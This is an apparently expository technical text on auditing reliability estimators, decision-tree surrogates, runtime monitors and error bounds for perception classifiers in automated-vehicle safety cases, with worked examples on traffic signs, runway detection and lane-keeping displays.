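# Auditing reliability estimators for perception classifiers in autonomous vehicle safety cases

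## The classifier, its reliability score and the safety argument

An automated vehicle detects its surroundings with perception components, software that turns camera, radar or laser data into statements such as "pedestrian ahead" or "speed limit 30". A perception classifier is a component that assigns a class to what the sensor picked up. Engineers build it by machine learning, so an algorithm derives its behaviour from a sample of data and no programmer writes that behaviour down. Kläs (2018) explains in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* that developers can therefore specify only in part what such a component should do, and cannot assure that it will behave as expected in all cases.

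The classifier will sometimes be wrong, and it helps to know when. A reliability estimator is a second mechanism that scores how likely each of the classifier's outputs is to be correct. Reliability here means only the probability that an output is correct under stated conditions. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) uses the word in nearly the same way, for the probability that a safety-relevant component behaves correctly in a given situation.

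If the estimator is also a neural network, its scores are about as hard to inspect as the classifier itself. One remedy is to examine a surrogate instead, which is a small, readable model, such as a decision tree, that reproduces the scores closely enough to stand in for the estimator. An audit is a documented examination of the estimator against stated criteria, on data that was not used to build it.

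### A sign in the rain

Suppose a car is driving through rain towards a 30 km/h speed limit sign, and water on the lens blurs the image. The classifier C receives the image and outputs "speed limit 30". On a slightly worse image it might have output "speed limit 80", which would be a misperception, meaning an output that differs from the truth. The estimator R gives the "speed limit 30" output a score of 0.95. The surrogate S is a decision tree with a few questions that anyone can follow (is it raining, is it dark, is the sign less than 40 pixels wide?). It gives a score of 0.93 for this image.

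*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) uses almost exactly this set-up. It starts from a German benchmark with 39,209 training images in 1,307 series, each showing one sign as the car approaches it. The benchmark has no record of the weather, so the researchers added nine kinds of quality deficit to the images, including rain, darkness, haze, dirt on the lens and motion blur. They kept separate data for training, calibrating and testing the uncertainty estimator. Because the rain was added by computer, the conditions of every image are known exactly, but the measured reliability holds for computer-made rain, and real water on a lens may have different effects.

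Kläs gives a reason to use a separate R instead of C's own confidence score. If an image has low resolution, C's answer deserves less trust, but knowing the resolution does not help C recognise the sign. Many training methods therefore discard such information, which makes the classifiers' own confidence scores worse.

Kläs also points out that nobody can check a single score from R. A person can look at the sign and decide whether C's output was right, but one correct output does not confirm a score of 0.95, because it is also consistent with a true probability of 0.6. Every audit of R can therefore only test scores over many outputs together.

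### Three comparisons

Let p be the true probability that C's output is correct under the conditions at hand, say for small signs in rain. An auditor estimates p by collecting many images of that kind, having people label them, and counting how often C was right. That leaves three gaps to measure:

- R against the real errors, |R − p|. A small gap means that the score is numerically right for these conditions. Calibration measures, which compare stated probabilities with observed frequencies, address this.
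- S against R, |S − R|. This is fidelity, how closely the surrogate matches the estimator on a stated set of inputs. It needs no labels. One runs both models on the same images and compares the numbers, which makes it the cheapest of the three to report.
- S against the real errors, |S − p|. A small gap means that someone who reads the tree learns something true about the classifier.

The triangle inequality ties them together:

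|S − p| ≤ |S − R| + |R − p|

The proof is that S − p equals (S − R) + (R − p), and the absolute value of a sum never exceeds the sum of the absolute values. The same bound holds for average gaps if all three averages use the same images and weights. For example, adding a fidelity figure from sunny test drives to a calibration figure from rainy ones does not give a valid bound.

Now suppose labelled images show that C classifies only 80 in 100 small signs correctly in rain, so p is 0.80. The surrogate S differs from the estimator by 0.02, and the estimator differs from p by 0.15. The inequality limits the error in S to 0.17, and the actual error is 0.13. The table compares this case with two other invented ones.

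| Case | p | R | S | Gap R to p | Gap S to R | Gap S to p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good copy of a bad score | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Bad copy of a good score | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Bad copy of a bad score, right by luck | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

The lucky case is perhaps the most dangerous, because an auditor who compared only the tree with the test results would be satisfied, but the vehicle acts on R, which still outputs 0.95. One small gap doesn't limit the size of the other two, though if any two are small, the third must be fairly small as well.

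### What the surrogate learned from

In the example, S is a surrogate of the estimator because it learned from R's scores. Developers can also skip R and train the tree directly on a record of where C was right and wrong, which produces a surrogate of the errors. The tree is then the estimator itself, so there is no opaque score behind it, and it only needs to be compared with the real errors.

Much of the published work on readable reliability models for perception takes this direct route. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) describes an "uncertainty wrapper" around a traffic sign recogniser. A decision tree sorts inputs into groups by quality factors such as rain or a dirty lens, and each group receives an estimate of how likely the recogniser is to be wrong. The estimates come from data that represent the intended use and were not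 used to grow the tree. Herd and colleagues take a similar approach without a tree, counting successes and failures separately for each driving situation. Such results are useful to a developer who wants a readable estimator from the start, but they do not show that a tree can stand in for an existing neural network R, because there was no such R to compare it with.

The literature does not always make clear whether a given model is a surrogate of the estimator or of the errors. In *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024) review 84 publications and define an interpretable surrogate as a readable model that approximates the behaviour of a black box. They remark that it is difficult to quantify how faithfully such models represent their originals. Their only perception example of a surrogate is a random forest (a model that combines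 the outputs of many decision trees) that predicts a "detection score" for a camera-based object detector from data about the environment. An object detector locates objects as well as naming them, and its hits and misses can count as right and wrong outputs. But the review leaves open whether the detection score is the detector's own confidence or its measured success. If it is the confidence, the forest is a surrogate of the estimator, and if it is the measured success, the forest is a surrogate of the errors. An auditor would have to test these two kinds of surrogate differently.

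### Where the vehicle drives, and how often

The "stated conditions" are defined by the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions for which the manufacturer designed the automated driving system. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, includes environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions among these conditions, along with the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. A reliability score has no backing outside the ODD. Kläs gives the example of a recogniser tested on German signs and then used on American roads.

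Herd and colleagues divide the ODD into situations by combining a few properties. For example, rain or no rain, low or high wind, and day or night give eight situations. They treat the probability of failure as roughly constant within each situation. The operational profile is the frequency of each situation in use. If C classifies 99 in 100 signs correctly in dry weather and 80 in 100 in rain, and one sign in ten appears in rain, its overall reliability is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.80, or 0.971. In a town where four signs in ten appear in rain, the same classifier's reliability would be 0.914.

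A single overall figure depends on the weather where it was measured, and it doesn't show which condition the classifier handles poorly. Herd and colleagues calculated separate figures for each situation for an object detector, and found local deficits and gaps in the data that one global failure rate had masked. But describing situations with just ten yes-or-no properties produces 1,024 of them, and most test fleets will have little or no data for many of these.

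### From a score to an action

A runtime monitor in the vehicle accepts or rejects the classifier's output during driving. The simplest kind applies a threshold to R. With a threshold of 0.9, it accepts the reading of the blurred sign, which scored 0.95, although readings of that kind are wrong one time in five. When the monitor rejects a reading, the vehicle needs a fallback, such as slowing down until a better image arrives.

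Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a larger arrangement called doer/checker/fallback. A main channel proposes what the vehicle should do, a checker either allows the proposal or intervenes, and a fallback channel can take over and bring the vehicle to a state of minimal risk. The checker judges planned movements, whereas the monitor in the sign example judges class labels, but errors are counted in much the same way. The checker can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by allowing something dangerous.

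Salako and Muhammad give an example of a log of 50,000 decisions from one narrow set of conditions, with two false alarms and two missed dangers. If the log recorded only "4 failures", an assessor could not tell how many, if any, were missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad show that even cautious attempts to work with such coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

The log must also include the ground truth for every entry, but an intervention can prevent anyone from observing it. If the vehicle brakes and nothing happens, braking may or may not have been necessary, so someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without it, usually in simulation. Traffic signs are easier to label because they stay in place, so someone can usually identify the sign from a sharper image taken a few metres further on, or from a map.

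### The safety case

Developers bring all this together in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Many draw it in goal structuring notation (GSN), a diagram language whose boxes stand for claims ("goals"), for the way a claim breaks down into smaller ones ("strategies") and for evidence ("solutions"), with further boxes for context and assumptions. A fragment for the sign classifier might read:

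- Goal 1: within the ODD, at most 1 in 100 of the sign readings that the monitor accepts is wrong.
  - Context: German roads, no snow, one named software version.
  - Assumption: at most 10% of the accepted readings come from rain.
  - Strategy: argue separately for dry weather and rain, then combine the two by the operational profile.
    - Goal 2: in dry weather at most 0.5 in 100 accepted readings is wrong. Solution: labelled dry test drives.
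    - Goal 3: in rain at most 5 in 100 accepted readings are wrong. Solution: labelled test drives in rain.

Goal 1 follows from Goals 2 and 3 by arithmetic, since 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.95 in 100. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) recommend using only deductive steps like this one inside the argument, so that generalising from test results happens only at the bottom, where evidence supports the claims. The monitor runs on R, so if the developer offered the printed tree S as the solution under Goal 3, the argument would fail unless someone had also shown, on images taken in rain, how far S is from R and how far R is from the real errors.

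Even a sound fragment like this one does not show that the vehicle is safe. Salay and colleagues quote two claims from an earlier safety case template, that crashes average at most 89 per million miles and that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images containing them. The template does not show how the second claim bears on the first. Linking them is difficult partly because some misperceptions can cause more harm than others. Failing to detect a nearby car may be hazardous when missing a distant one is benign, and often it takes a run of errors over several images to do harm. In the German benchmark, which has about thirty images per sign, one wrong reading may not matter, but wrong readings all the way up to the sign could lead the car to drive at 80 in a 30 zone. A hazardous misperception is a misperception, or a run of them, that can lead to harm in the current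 driving situation. The plain error rate of C does not count these separately.

### Who audits

The developer can see the inner workings of C and R, the training data and the labelled test drives, and can run all three comparisons at will. It also has the most to gain from a good result and the most opportunities to accidentally fit S to the test images.

The contract determines what an independent assessor can access. An assessor who is allowed to run new labelled images through C, R and S can repeat everything. If only recorded logs are available, the audit depends on what somebody chose to record. Salako and Muhammad observe that people have often gathered such data for a different purpose or found the necessary detail too expensive to collect.

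The approval authority is less closely involved. Under the original 2022 wording of the EU regulation, which the Commission has since amended, the manufacturer submits a formal documentation package. It keeps confidential analysis data itself but must open them for inspection, for instance at its engineering site. The authority spot-checks whether the safety argument is understandable, logical and implemented, and has tests carried out on the track and on the road. The regulation also requires periodic independent internal audits, but these examine whether the company follows its own processes and need not cover R. The worldwide rules that a UN forum adopted in June 2026 take a similar approach. According to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts relied more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than on pass/fail tests.

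Track tests show how the vehicle behaves at a wet sign, but they don't necessarily reveal the score behind that behaviour. The same EU text asks the manufacturer to describe how each input variable affects the driving system, and a readable tree is a natural way to do so. An inspector who receives one can read S directly, but will probably have to rely on the manufacturer's own measurements of how far S is from R and how far R is from the real errors.

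## What a reliability estimator measures, and how it is tested

How closely R matches the real errors depends partly on the information it uses. Some estimators use only the classifier's output for the current image. Others run several versions of the classifier, compare the image with the training data, or use a separate model to predict failures from the image. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) surveyed these methods and found the published experiments too contradictory to say which ones work.

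### Where the score comes from

The easiest estimator to obtain is C's own confidence. Most classifiers end with a formula called softmax, which turns the raw score z of each class into e^z divided by the sum of e^z over all classes, so that the results add up to 1. If the raw scores for "30", "80" and "50" are 4, 1 and 0, the confidence in "30" is 0.94. If training had made all three raw scores twice as large, C would still answer "30", but with a confidence of 0.997. The formula does not tie confidence to how often C is right, and in practice confidence is often too high. Engineers can correct its overall level by dividing the raw scores by a constant fitted to labelled images (temperature scaling), but this adds no information about the image. According to Ferreira and colleagues, methods that rework the softmax output have shown promise at detecting unfamiliar objects and corrupted images,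 but seem to do worse at detecting the classifier's actual errors.

A second approach is to compare the outputs of several classifiers. An ensemble is a set of networks trained for the same task, often from different random starting points. If nine out of ten networks output "30", the reading gets a high score, and if only six do, it gets a low one. Bayesian neural networks use a related idea and give every weight a probability distribution instead of a single value. *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2023) explains that exact Bayesian calculations are too slow for real robots. The usual approximation, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the same image through one network several times and switches off a different random selection of units each time. Running time and memory grow in proportion to the number of networks or runs, which is a problem in a vehicle that has milliseconds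 to decide. Agreement can also be misleading, because networks trained on the same images may make the same mistakes.

Out-of-distribution detectors measure how far an image lies from the training data. One common design uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. Because the network was trained only on the training images, it rebuilds unusual ones badly, and the size of the error is used as the score. These detectors suit a running vehicle because they need no labels. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 works from all fields of application, notes that correct labels are often unavailable during operation, so engineers watch for shifts in the data instead. But a classifier can read an unfamiliar sign correctly and fail on familiar images. If the training data included plenty of small signs in rain,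 for example, a detector of this kind would not be expected to flag them, even though C gets one in five of them wrong.

Introspection avoids this mismatch by learning from the perception component's errors. Developers collect images on which the component succeeded or failed, and train a second network to predict failure from the image alone. The uncertainty wrapper from the sign example is similar but uses a decision tree instead of a second network. Introspection is limited by the supply of failures to learn from. Rabiee and Biswas point out that earlier versions needed enough labelled failures before deployment, and they propose that the robot generate its own labels by checking whether its sensors agree over time.

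Such cross-checks can also serve as monitors themselves. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) compares the outputs of a vehicle's perception modules, such as the obstacles detected by the camera and by the laser scanner, and uses the disagreements to work out which module has probably failed. In driving-simulator tests, a check typically took less than five milliseconds. The method works best for geometry. A laser scanner can confirm that an object is standing at the roadside, but it is much less help in distinguishing a 30 speed-limit sign from an 80.

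### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction can use almost any of these scores to output a set of classes instead of one class. The set is mathematically guaranteed to contain the true class with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

The simplest version uses n labelled images held out from training. For each image, the developer computes the misfit of the true class, for instance 1 minus C's confidence in that class. The developer sorts the n misfits from smallest to largest and takes the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold q. For a new image, the set contains every class whose misfit is at most q. If the new image comes from the same source as the n labelled ones, the misfit of its true class is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the order, so the set contains the true class at least 90% of the time. This holds regardless of the quality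 of C, though a poor classifier produces larger sets.

The guarantee covers the average over all images. Suppose nine signs in ten appear in dry weather, and the sets contain the true sign 95% of the time in dry weather but only 45% of the time in rain. The average is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90, which meets the guarantee despite the poor result in rain. In the town where four signs in ten appear in rain, the same sets would contain the true sign only 75% of the time. The guarantee doesn't apply there, because the town's images don't come from the same source as the labelled ones. A developer who needs a guarantee for rain can compute a separate q from labelled rain images, if there are enough of them.

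The 90% applies to all readings together and is not guaranteed for those whose set contains just one class. A monitor that accepts only those readings, which is a natural rule, can therefore have a higher error rate than 10%. If 60 of 100 sets contain one class and all ten misses are among them, one in six accepted readings is wrong.

### Calibration and ranking

Let r be the score of a reading, and let y be 1 if the reading is right and 0 if it is wrong. To compute calibration error, the auditor sorts the readings into groups with similar scores, finds the gap between the average score and the share of right readings in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. The result depends somewhat on how the auditor draws the groups. The Brier score is the average of (r − y)² over all readings, so it needs no groups. Lower values are better for both measures.

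Ranking measures depend only on the order of the scores. The best-known is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen right reading has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 is perfect, and random scores give 0.5. Ferreira and colleagues list several alternatives. One is the share of wrong readings the monitor rejects when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the right ones. This is closer to how a vehicle operates, since it has to use a single threshold.

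An error-versus-rejection curve shows how the error rate among the remaining readings changes as the monitor rejects more of the lowest-scoring readings. The curve falls quickly if the scores are useful and stays flat if they are random.

The classifier in the earlier example is right on 99% of signs in dry weather and 80% in rain, and it sees one sign in ten in rain. Over 1,000 readings, it misreads 9 of the 900 signs in dry weather and 20 of the 100 in rain. The table compares three invented estimators on these readings.

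| Estimator | Score, dry | Score, rain | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC | Error rate after rejecting 100 readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0 | 0.028 | 0.50 | 2.9% |
| By weather | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.80 | 1.0% |
| By weather, too low | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.110 | 0.80 | 1.0% |

The constant estimator is perfectly calibrated on average, because 971 readings in 1,000 are right. But it is useless for ranking because it gives every reading the same score. However many readings the monitor rejects, the error rate among the readings it accepts stays at 2.9% on average. In rain the estimator's score is too high by 0.17, which the overall calibration error does not show. The third estimator ranks readings as well as the second but is poorly calibrated, so its score of 0.70 should not be read as a probability.

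The Brier score responds to both faults, but here it is nearly the same for the first two estimators. When errors are rare, even a constant estimate gets a Brier score close to zero. An auditor who sees a score as low as 0.028 in a manufacturer's report should first calculate what a constant estimate would score on the same data.

### What a monitor gains and what it costs

None of these measures says what happens when the vehicle acts on the score. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, define three that do. They assign every prediction a safety return, which adds up how safe the vehicle's subsequent states are, and a mission return, which adds up its progress towards its destination. Each measure is an average over the ODD, weighted by how often each input occurs:

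- Safety gain is the safety return with the monitor minus the safety return without it.
- Residual hazard is the safety return with perfect perception minus the safety return with the actual classifier and its monitor.
- Availability cost is the mission return without the monitor minus the mission return with it.

A monitor that never intervenes does not change the vehicle's behaviour. The mission return is therefore the same with and without it for every input, so the availability cost, which is the difference between the two returns, is zero. The safety gain is also zero. The residual hazard therefore equals the hazard of the unmonitored classifier, because safety gain and residual hazard always add up to that hazard. A manufacturer that reports only a low availability cost has not shown that its monitor makes the vehicle safer.

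Nobody can compute the full returns for a real vehicle, so researchers usually count images instead. Safety gain becomes the share of all images that are misclassified and rejected, residual hazard the share that are misclassified and accepted, and availability cost the share that are correctly classified and rejected. With a threshold of 0.9, the constant estimator in the table rejects nothing, so its three values are 0, 0.029 and 0. The second estimator rejects every reading in rain, which gives 0.020, 0.009 and 0.080. The third rejects every reading, so the car can never use a sign, and its residual hazard is 0 and its availability cost 0.971.

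Counting errors gives them all the same weight, so reading "80" on a 30 sign counts as much as reading "30" on an 80 sign. Guerin and colleagues observe that most work on classifiers makes this assumption implicitly. Counting also treats every rejection of a wrong reading as a gain, but an emergency stop on a motorway can be more dangerous than the misperception that triggered it. Under the full definition, the safety gain can be negative. Still, the three measures make different monitors comparable, and *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses them to benchmark a monitor made of readable fuzzy rules.

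### A drone in a forest

The idea of predicting perception failures from the raw image is about a decade old in robotics. *Introspective Perception* (Daftry, Zeng and colleagues, 2016) studied a small drone that flew between trees using a single forward camera. The drone's perception system estimated depth rather than classifying objects, but the question of when to trust it was the same. The researchers recorded 60,000 images in summer and winter, with a stereo camera alongside to provide ground-truth depth. They trained on 50,000 images and validated on 10,000, keeping continuous stretches of video together so that near-identical neighbouring frames would not appear in both sets.

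The introspection model consisted of two neural networks, one for single frames and one for the motion between frames, and a simpler model that turned their output into a failure score between 0 and 1. It learned from how well the depth system had sorted possible flight paths by whether they would end in a collision. At run time it needed only the images, so it could raise an alarm before the depth system finished.

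Daftry and colleagues used error-versus-rejection curves to compare introspection with the depth system's own uncertainty. Introspection performed better for all three depth methods they tested. The least accurate method's own uncertainty did little better than chance. This is a good argument against relying on self-reported confidence, because the perception systems that most need a monitor may be the ones whose confidence is least informative.

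The team then used the score to control the drone. When the score exceeded 0.5, the drone flew sideways or up and down for three seconds to get a better view. It covered about 1,000 metres on average without crashing. This result is harder to interpret because it tests the score together with an evasive manoeuvre that the researchers had designed by hand for failures they already knew about.

### Monitors that reject almost at random

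Later comparisons have been less encouraging. Ferreira and colleagues mention an earlier test in which several published detection methods gave unsatisfactory results, despite good results in their original papers. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, give enough figures to check one case in detail. They trained an object detector to find the runway in images from a landing aircraft, using 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways, and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. They counted the detector as wrong on an image if it missed the runway or reported one in the wrong place. By this strict standard, it was wrong on 20.2% of the test images.

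They added three monitors. The ODD monitor rejects an image if the aircraft's position or attitude is outside the range the designers specified. The out-of-distribution monitor rejects an image if its brightness, colour saturation or one of two other simple properties is extreme compared with the training images. The third, which they call an out-of-model-scope monitor, uses values inside the detector to reject detections that do not resemble correct ones from training. The last column of the table is calculated from the others by dividing the safety gain by the share of all images that the monitor rejected.

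| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Share of rejected images that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | – |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 22% |
| Out-of-distribution | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 21% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 38% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 24% |

If a monitor rejected images at random, 20% of those it rejected would be wrong. The ODD monitor rejected about 453 images, of which about 102 were wrong. Random rejection would have caught about 92, and chance could easily explain the difference. The out-of-distribution monitor did no better. Only the monitor that uses the detector's internal state clearly beat chance. Together, the three monitors caught nearly half of the errors, but they rejected 41% of the images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught about 41% of the errors.

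An ODD monitor is meant to enforce the limits of the design, and it can do this properly even if the detector works just as well outside them. In that case, however, the monitor's result is poor evidence about whether a particular detector output is correct.

The researchers also tested the second and third monitors on images corrupted with fog, blur, noise and excess brightness. In light fog, the detector was wrong on 24% of the images. The out-of-distribution monitor rejected 40% of the images, and the detector was wrong on 22% of those, slightly less than the 24% expected from rejecting images at random. Under medium random noise, this monitor rejected every image, which brought the residual hazard to zero but made the detector useless. The out-of-model-scope monitor also failed under the same noise. The detector was wrong on 60% of all the images but on only 20% of those this monitor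 rejected, so the monitor mostly rejected images that the detector had got right.

Dario and colleagues acknowledge that the out-of-distribution monitor can greatly reduce availability, but consider its high rejection rate acceptable because such corruptions are fairly rare in practice. They may be rare for aircraft that land only in clear daylight, but a road vehicle will meet fog regularly. Dario and colleagues still conclude that none of the monitors leaves the system available enough for safety-critical use. Since the experiment used simple monitors and one small detector, it doesn't show that better ones would fail too. It does show that a safety gain means little unless the loss of availability and the lottery figure are reported with it.

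### What a car tells its driver

Most published tests use research systems, but *Silence Is Not Assurance* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studied cars that people can buy. Lane keeping assist steers a car gently back between the lane markings, and the dashboard shows whether the system currently detects them. This display is a crude, binary reliability signal.

The data cover 39,800 seconds of driving in 13 models from Toyota (including Lexus), Hyundai and Honda, drawn from a collection of situations where lane keeping is difficult. A separate device behind the windscreen, with its own camera and software, recorded its confidence in the lane lines on the same road. No one had labelled, second by second, whether the markings were really visible.

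The researchers therefore used a latent-class model, a method from medicine for judging diagnostic tests when no perfect test exists. They assumed that in each second the markings were either hard to perceive or not, and that three signals reflected this imperfectly: the dashboard display, low confidence in the second camera system, and hard steering by the driver within the next three seconds. Three yes-or-no signals can form eight patterns. If the signals err independently, the frequencies of these patterns are just enough to work out how often the markings are hard to perceive and how often each signal is wrong.

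The model estimated that 13% of seconds were difficult. The display showed "not detected" in only 47% of these (95% confidence interval 34% to 62%), whereas the second camera system's confidence was low in 80%. In half of the periods when that confidence stayed low for at least two seconds, the display never reported a problem. When the display showed "detected", the markings were fine 92% of the time, only slightly more than the 87% across all seconds.

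Road conditions explained little of what the display showed. A statistical model given only the car model predicted the display with an AUROC of 0.73, and adding the state of the markings, light, traffic, speed and other conditions raised this only to 0.80. Toyota's display reported a problem less often on faded markings than on clear ones. The display reported a problem in 44% of the difficult seconds for Hyundai, 46% for Toyota and 79% for Honda, though the Honda figure comes from a single car model, and the cars drove on different roads.

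The lack of a warning may matter most when the driver is leaving the steering to the car. If the display then read "detected" while the second camera system had low confidence, the car's position in the lane varied about 60% more over the next three seconds than when the two agreed that the lane was visible. But position was measured by the same second camera system, which is noisier when its confidence is low. Yang and colleagues therefore treat this as an association, although the difference was just as large where lane markings were clear.

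The 47% also calls for caution, because the model's hidden "difficult" state follows the second camera system closely. The figure therefore largely measures how often the display agrees with that system, and a direct count gives nearly the same number, 45%. The two systems may also fail on the same scenes, which would violate the assumption that their errors are independent. Allowing for this lowered the estimate to between 39% and 45%, so the 47% probably makes the display look better than it is.

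The study cannot distinguish the car's perception from its display. The software may have produced low confidence in many of the seconds without a warning, and a rule meant to spare drivers nuisance warnings may have kept it off the dashboard. An auditor who wants to judge R therefore needs the logged scores from before any such rule is applied.

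## Decision trees with an error bound in every leaf

The uncertainty wrapper, described above as a decision tree around a traffic sign recogniser, is a reliability estimator that a person can read. The Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering (IESE) in Germany developed it, and Kläs and Sembach (2019) set out the mathematics in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models*. The wrapper treats C as a black box and leaves its outputs unchanged. To each output it attaches an uncertainty u, an upper bound on the probability that the output is wrong. The reliability score R is 1 − u. The tree is a surrogate of C's errors because it learns directly from them.

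### Three sources of uncertainty

The method sorts the causes of wrong outputs into three groups:

- Model fit: C has limits of its own, for example because it had too little training data.
- Input quality: rain, darkness or a dirty lens makes some images harder to read than others.
- Scope compliance: the car may be somewhere C was never meant to work, such as a country with different signs.

Kläs and Jöckel, in *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, illustrate error bounds with a recogniser that reads "speed limit 50". At a confidence level of 99.99%, the upper bound on the probability of an error is 0.2% in Germany in dry weather, 1.7% with 7 mm of rain per hour, and 100% in New York, which is outside the recogniser's scope.

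The division is useful because the remedies differ. More training data may improve model fit, a cleaner lens helps with input quality, and the car should stop using C outside the scope. But the wrapper's figures don't separate the causes cleanly. If C misreads signs in rain because it saw few rainy images in training, the errors appear under input quality, even though better training would fix them.

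### Growing and calibrating the tree

Experts first list the quality factors that might affect C, and the developer finds a way to measure each one. A table then records these factors for each labelled image and whether C was right about it.

The tree-growing algorithm tries many yes-or-no questions about the factors and keeps the one that best separates right readings from wrong ones. The Gini index, a common measure of how mixed a group is, equals 2e(1 − e) for a group with error rate e. It is zero if the readings are all right or all wrong. In the earlier example, C misread 29 of 1,000 signs, so the index before any split is 2 × 0.029 × 0.971 = 0.056. Asking "is it raining?" splits the readings into 900 dry ones with an index of 0.020 and 100 in rain with an index of 0.320. This lowers the weighted average to 0.050. The algorithm then repeats the search within each group. The groups at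 the ends of the branches are the leaves, and every reading in a leaf gets the same score.

The error rates in the best leaves tend to be too low at this point, because the algorithm chose its questions to fit these particular images. The developer therefore runs a fresh set of labelled images through the finished tree and recounts the errors in each leaf. This calibration set must also match the operational profile. In the traffic sign study described earlier, the training images showed every quality deficit at low, medium and high intensity, so that the tree could learn from plenty of bad images. For the calibration images, the researchers drew realistic combinations of conditions from German weather records and street locations.

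### One leaf by hand

Consider a leaf for large signs in dry daylight. It contains 1,000 calibration images, and C read all of them correctly. The observed error rate is zero, but the true rate u could be higher. If it were, the probability of 1,000 correct readings in a row would be (1 − u)^1000. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of u at which this probability falls to 5%:

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) = 0.0030

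At 99.9% confidence, 0.001 replaces 0.05 and the bound is 0.0069. For n error-free cases, the bound is roughly 3/n at 95% confidence and 6.9/n at 99.9%. If the leaf contains errors, the bound is the error rate u at which the probability of seeing that many errors or fewer falls to 5% for 95% confidence, or 0.1% for 99.9%.

| Calibration cases in the leaf | Errors | Bound at 95% | Bound at 99.9% |
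|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 1.5% | 3.4% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.30% | 0.69% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 69,000 | 0 | 0.004% | 0.01% |

An error bound of 0.01% at 99.9% confidence requires about 69,000 error-free cases in a single leaf. The 0.2% bound for dry weather in Kläs and Jöckel's example would require at least 4,600 at their confidence level.

At a 95% confidence level, the procedure gives a bound that is too low for up to one calibration set in twenty. A tree with eight levels of splits can have 256 leaves, so the expected number of bounds that are too low can be as high as about 13. At 99.9%, it is at most 0.26. This is a good reason for the high confidence levels in the wrapper studies, and an auditor who finds 95% in a safety case should ask how many leaves the tree has.

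Small leaves are a problem because, as Kläs points out, images with a particular quality problem may be rare in representative data and hard to collect. In the traffic sign study, the researchers pruned the tree until every leaf had at least 200 calibration cases. Pruning removes a question and merges the leaves below it. Suppose the leaf for heavy rain at night has 100 images from a calibration set of 100,000, and C misreads 30 of the 100. The developer merges this leaf with a neighbour that has 1,900 images and 38 errors. The new leaf has 68 errors in 2,000 images, and its bound is about 5% at 99.9% confidence. The bound is correct for the leaf as a whole, but on a drive through heavy rain at night C will be wrong 30% of the time.

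### What counts as a case

These calculations assume the calibration cases are independent draws from the conditions of use. Successive images of a sign violate this assumption because dirt on the lens in one image is still there in the next.

The calibration set in the traffic sign study shows how much this could matter. It came from 392 series of images, each showing one sign. The researchers applied 28 sets of conditions to each series and took ten images from each version, for 109,760 images in total. If all the images were independent and error-free, they would support a bound of 0.006% at 99.9% confidence. If each series counted as only one case, because C either can or cannot read that sign, the bound would be 1.7%. The correct bound is somewhere between these two values, but the binomial formula doesn't determine where.

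In tests on 392 other series, the bounds were almost never too low. This is somewhat reassuring, but the weather in those images was also computer-generated. A developer who wants the formula to apply can use one image per sign, but would then need 69,000 different signs for the strictest bound in the table.

Wrong labels weaken the bound too. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, work through a test with 100,000 images of stop signs. They can claim a miss rate below 0.2% at 99.99% confidence only if the recogniser misses at most 148 signs. If one label in 1,000 may be wrong, and every wrong label could hide a miss, the limit falls to 63. A leaf with such labels therefore cannot achieve a bound of 0.01%, however many images it contains.

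### Inside or outside the scope

A leaf's bound applies only while the car is inside the intended scope. Let s be the probability that it is outside. The overall probability of an error is then

P(wrong) = P(wrong | inside) × (1 − s) + P(wrong | outside) × s

Nobody can collect a representative sample of everything outside the scope, so Kläs and Sembach assume the worst, that every output there is wrong. With the leaf's bound for the inside, the combined uncertainty is

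u = u_leaf × (1 − s) + s

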